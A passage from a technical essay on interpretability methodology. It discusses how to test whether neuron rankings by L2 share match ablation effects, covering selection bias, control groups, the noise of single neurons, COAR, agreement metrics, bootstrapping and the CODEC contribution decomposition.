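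Sorting thousands of neurons by their effects will produce a group with a large combined effect even if none of the neurons is special. Suppose that changing any one of GPT-2 small's neurons moves the output by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 logits, and that these effects add up. The 100 neurons with the largest positive effects would average about 0.031 logits each, so changing them all would raise the output by about 3.1 logits. Changing 100 random neurons would typically move it by about 0.1 logits. Sorting alone would therefore make the selected group's effect about 30 times as large as the random group's.

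A larger effect than random neurons therefore shows that the selection worked, but not that the network has a small, dedicated mechanism for the behaviour. Confirming a specific prediction would be more convincing, for example that a certain neuron promotes the names of capitals however the question is worded and has little effect on other answers. The useful test of L2 share is to compare its list with equally long lists chosen in other ways, such as by activation size or gradient.

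Measurement error makes selected effects look even larger. If every true effect were zero and each measurement had a random error of about 0.1 logits, the largest of 36,864 measurements would still be about 0.42. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that it is worst with small samples, noisy data and options that are nearly tied. Choosing on one part of the data and measuring on another brings the bias close to zero, but leaves less data for each step. Measuring again on new inputs would remove the 0.42 in this example but not the 3.1 in the earlier one, which came from real effects.

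### Control neurons

A group of random neurons shows how much of the damage is general. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, most of the damage from the longer lists was general. One random group isn't enough because random groups also vary. If a group chosen in advance does more damage than all of 19 random groups, the probability of this happening by luck is only 1 in 20.

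Random neurons may also be less active than the selected ones, in which case ablating them changes less. One remedy is Yavuz's extra control, a group of highly active neurons with small estimated effects. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead matches the size of the change. It moves the activations of neurons specific to one language to their averages on other languages. As a control, it moves the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving the random neurons did about 1% as much damage as moving the language-specific ones.

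That is a strong control, but a standard deviation may be a much larger change for one neuron than for another, and some neurons have larger output weights. A stricter control would also match neurons on raw activation size and output weights. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) includes a control group of neurons with large weights. It also reports how many random neurons it takes to do as much damage as the selected ones. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy on all four benchmarks fell to zero only when the random group approached 10% of all neurons.

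### Single neurons and groups

Most single neurons may have effects too small to rank. Mishra ablated MLP neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and compared their effects on two halves of the data. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. A typical neuron changed the loss by about 0.00002 nats, less than the 0.0001 that rounding alone could produce.

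This noise limits how strongly L2 shares can correlate with the measured effects. By the standard formulas for measurement error, if the halves correlate at 0.06, even a perfect predictor would correlate at only about 0.33 with the effects measured on all of the data. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.2 might conclude that shares are a poor guide, when much of the problem was measurement noise. For groups of 100 neurons, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.94.

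Mishra explains the results by cancellation between neurons. The effects of the individual neurons added up to a fall in loss in all 50 groups, but ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them. A small constant error in every measurement could also produce this pattern, since the sum would include the error 100 times and the whole-group measurement would include it only once. Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital questions had much larger effects, and the sum of these effects almost exactly matched the effect of ablating the neurons together.

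Intervening on one neuron at a time therefore suits a few strong candidates, while ordinary neurons are better tested in groups. For example, a researcher could sort the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small layer by L2 share, divide the list into about 30 groups of 100, and check whether groups with larger total shares have larger effects.

An earlier method, COAR, estimates individual effects from group ablations. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablate a random 5% or 10% of a network's components, record the output, and repeat this many thousands of times. A linear regression then gives each component a score, so that adding up the scores of the components still in place predicts the output. This table shows how well the predictions correlated with the results of new random ablations in three image classifiers:

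| Network | Components | Ablation runs | COAR | Ablating one at a time | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

COAR predicted best in every network, but it needed between 2 and 22 times as many runs as ablating each component once. It also had an advantage in this test, because the new ablations were of the same kind as those used to fit its scores. When Shah and colleagues ablated 10% of ResNet-50 instead of 5%, COAR's correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48. The components were convolutional filters and rows of weight matrices, so the exact figures may differ for MLP neurons.

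COAR can detect some of the redundancy that single ablations miss. In the OR gate, removing A matters only if B is also missing. If we remove each neuron at random 5% of the time, A's score is 0.05, whereas ablating A alone gives 0. A score that small is easy to miss among thousands of noisy ones. Removing each neuron half of the time would raise the score to ½, which is also A's Shapley value, but removing half of the neurons in a real network would probably destroy the behaviour.

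### Reporting the agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Most neurons in a layer have tiny shares and tiny effects, so the correlation depends mainly on neurons too minor to list as important. Top-k overlap compares only the neurons at the top. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) defines it as the fraction of the k neurons with the largest ablation effects that are also among the k with the largest weights. A researcher can use shares in place of weights. For top-10 lists in a layer of 3,072 neurons, the overlap expected by chance is 0.3%.

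Rank correlation and top-k overlap can give very different impressions. In *FlyHack*, using the wrong replacement value sharply cut the rank correlation, but the gradient's top 20 still included 49% of the 20 most important connections, compared with 66% for the right value. Overlap also depends on k. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* scored neurons in Pythia-1B with and without effects that pass through later MLPs. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024, so reporting the overlap for several values of k is better.

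The bootstrap is the usual way to get intervals. It draws inputs at random with replacement, recalculates the result and repeats this many times. The resampling should cover the data used to choose neurons as well as the test data. In one of Mishra's models, the gap in accuracy between two ways of choosing heads had a standard deviation of 10 points across different selection samples. Resampling only the test questions would have missed this variation.

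### Information gain compared with ablation

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared a ranking based on recorded activations with one based on ablation. Five Qwen and Gemma models had to copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. The researchers found the attention heads that mattered for this, then ranked the coordinates of those heads' outputs. (They call these coordinates neurons, but they aren't MLP neurons.)

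One ranking used information gain, which is how much knowing a coordinate's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt asks about the record or is an ordinary arithmetic question. The other used the fall in the log-probability of the right answer after setting the coordinate to zero. The two rankings had the same top coordinate in only one of the five models. In three others, the top coordinates were different but belonged to the same head, though in Qwen3-8B the head had to be the same because only one had passed the selection. In the fifth model, the top coordinates belonged to different heads.

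This supports the view that activation statistics can't replace interventions, but it may overstate the disagreement for MLP neurons. Two rankings can be similar overall and still have different top entries. As with the residual stream, one could rotate a standard attention head's output without changing the network's behaviour, so there may be no special coordinate to find. The results come from a single run per model.

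Kadir and colleagues also built detectors that used only the top coordinate from the ablation ranking to recognise prompts about network records. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random prompt about network records than to a random prompt of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5. On new prompts from the original source, four of the five detectors scored at least 0.97. On records from a different source, the scores of these four fell to between 0.29 and 0.87, while detectors that used whole heads stayed at 0.97 or above. A ranking should therefore also be tested on inputs from other sources, because testing on held-out data from the original source isn't always enough.

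### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

If L2 shares fail these tests, a researcher can change the input to the decomposition. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduces CODEC, which uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the logit of the model's top class. CODEC then trains a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of on the activations.

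One experiment compared contributions with activations in ResNet-50, treating each channel (one filter's output across the whole image) as a unit. Autoencoders reconstructed the two about equally well, with an average R² of 0.85 for contributions and 0.84 for activations. But contributions were concentrated in fewer channels, and the directions found in them correlated more strongly with image classes, especially in the middle layers. When channels were chosen using these directions, fewer had to be ablated to destroy the model's ability to recognise a class. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy, with little effect on other classes.

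The ablations are better evidence than the correlation with classes, which is partly built in because the contributions are to the logit of the class that the model chose. In a vision transformer, contributions again worked better than activations, but ablation was less effective overall than in ResNet-50.

PCA would also work on contributions, which are activations multiplied by their gradients. In the earlier two-neuron example with the gradient (0.1, 1.0), A's contribution has a variance of 0.17 and B's has a variance of 10, with a covariance of 1.2. Their first component gives A a share of 1.4% and B 98.6%, compared with 64% and 36% for the activations. These shares correctly rank B first but exaggerate the gap, since A has 12% of the effect of steering along the original component. Doubling B's activations and halving its outgoing weights would no longer change the shares, because B's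 gradient would halve too. However, contributions depend on the output measure, so a researcher would need a new decomposition for each behaviour.
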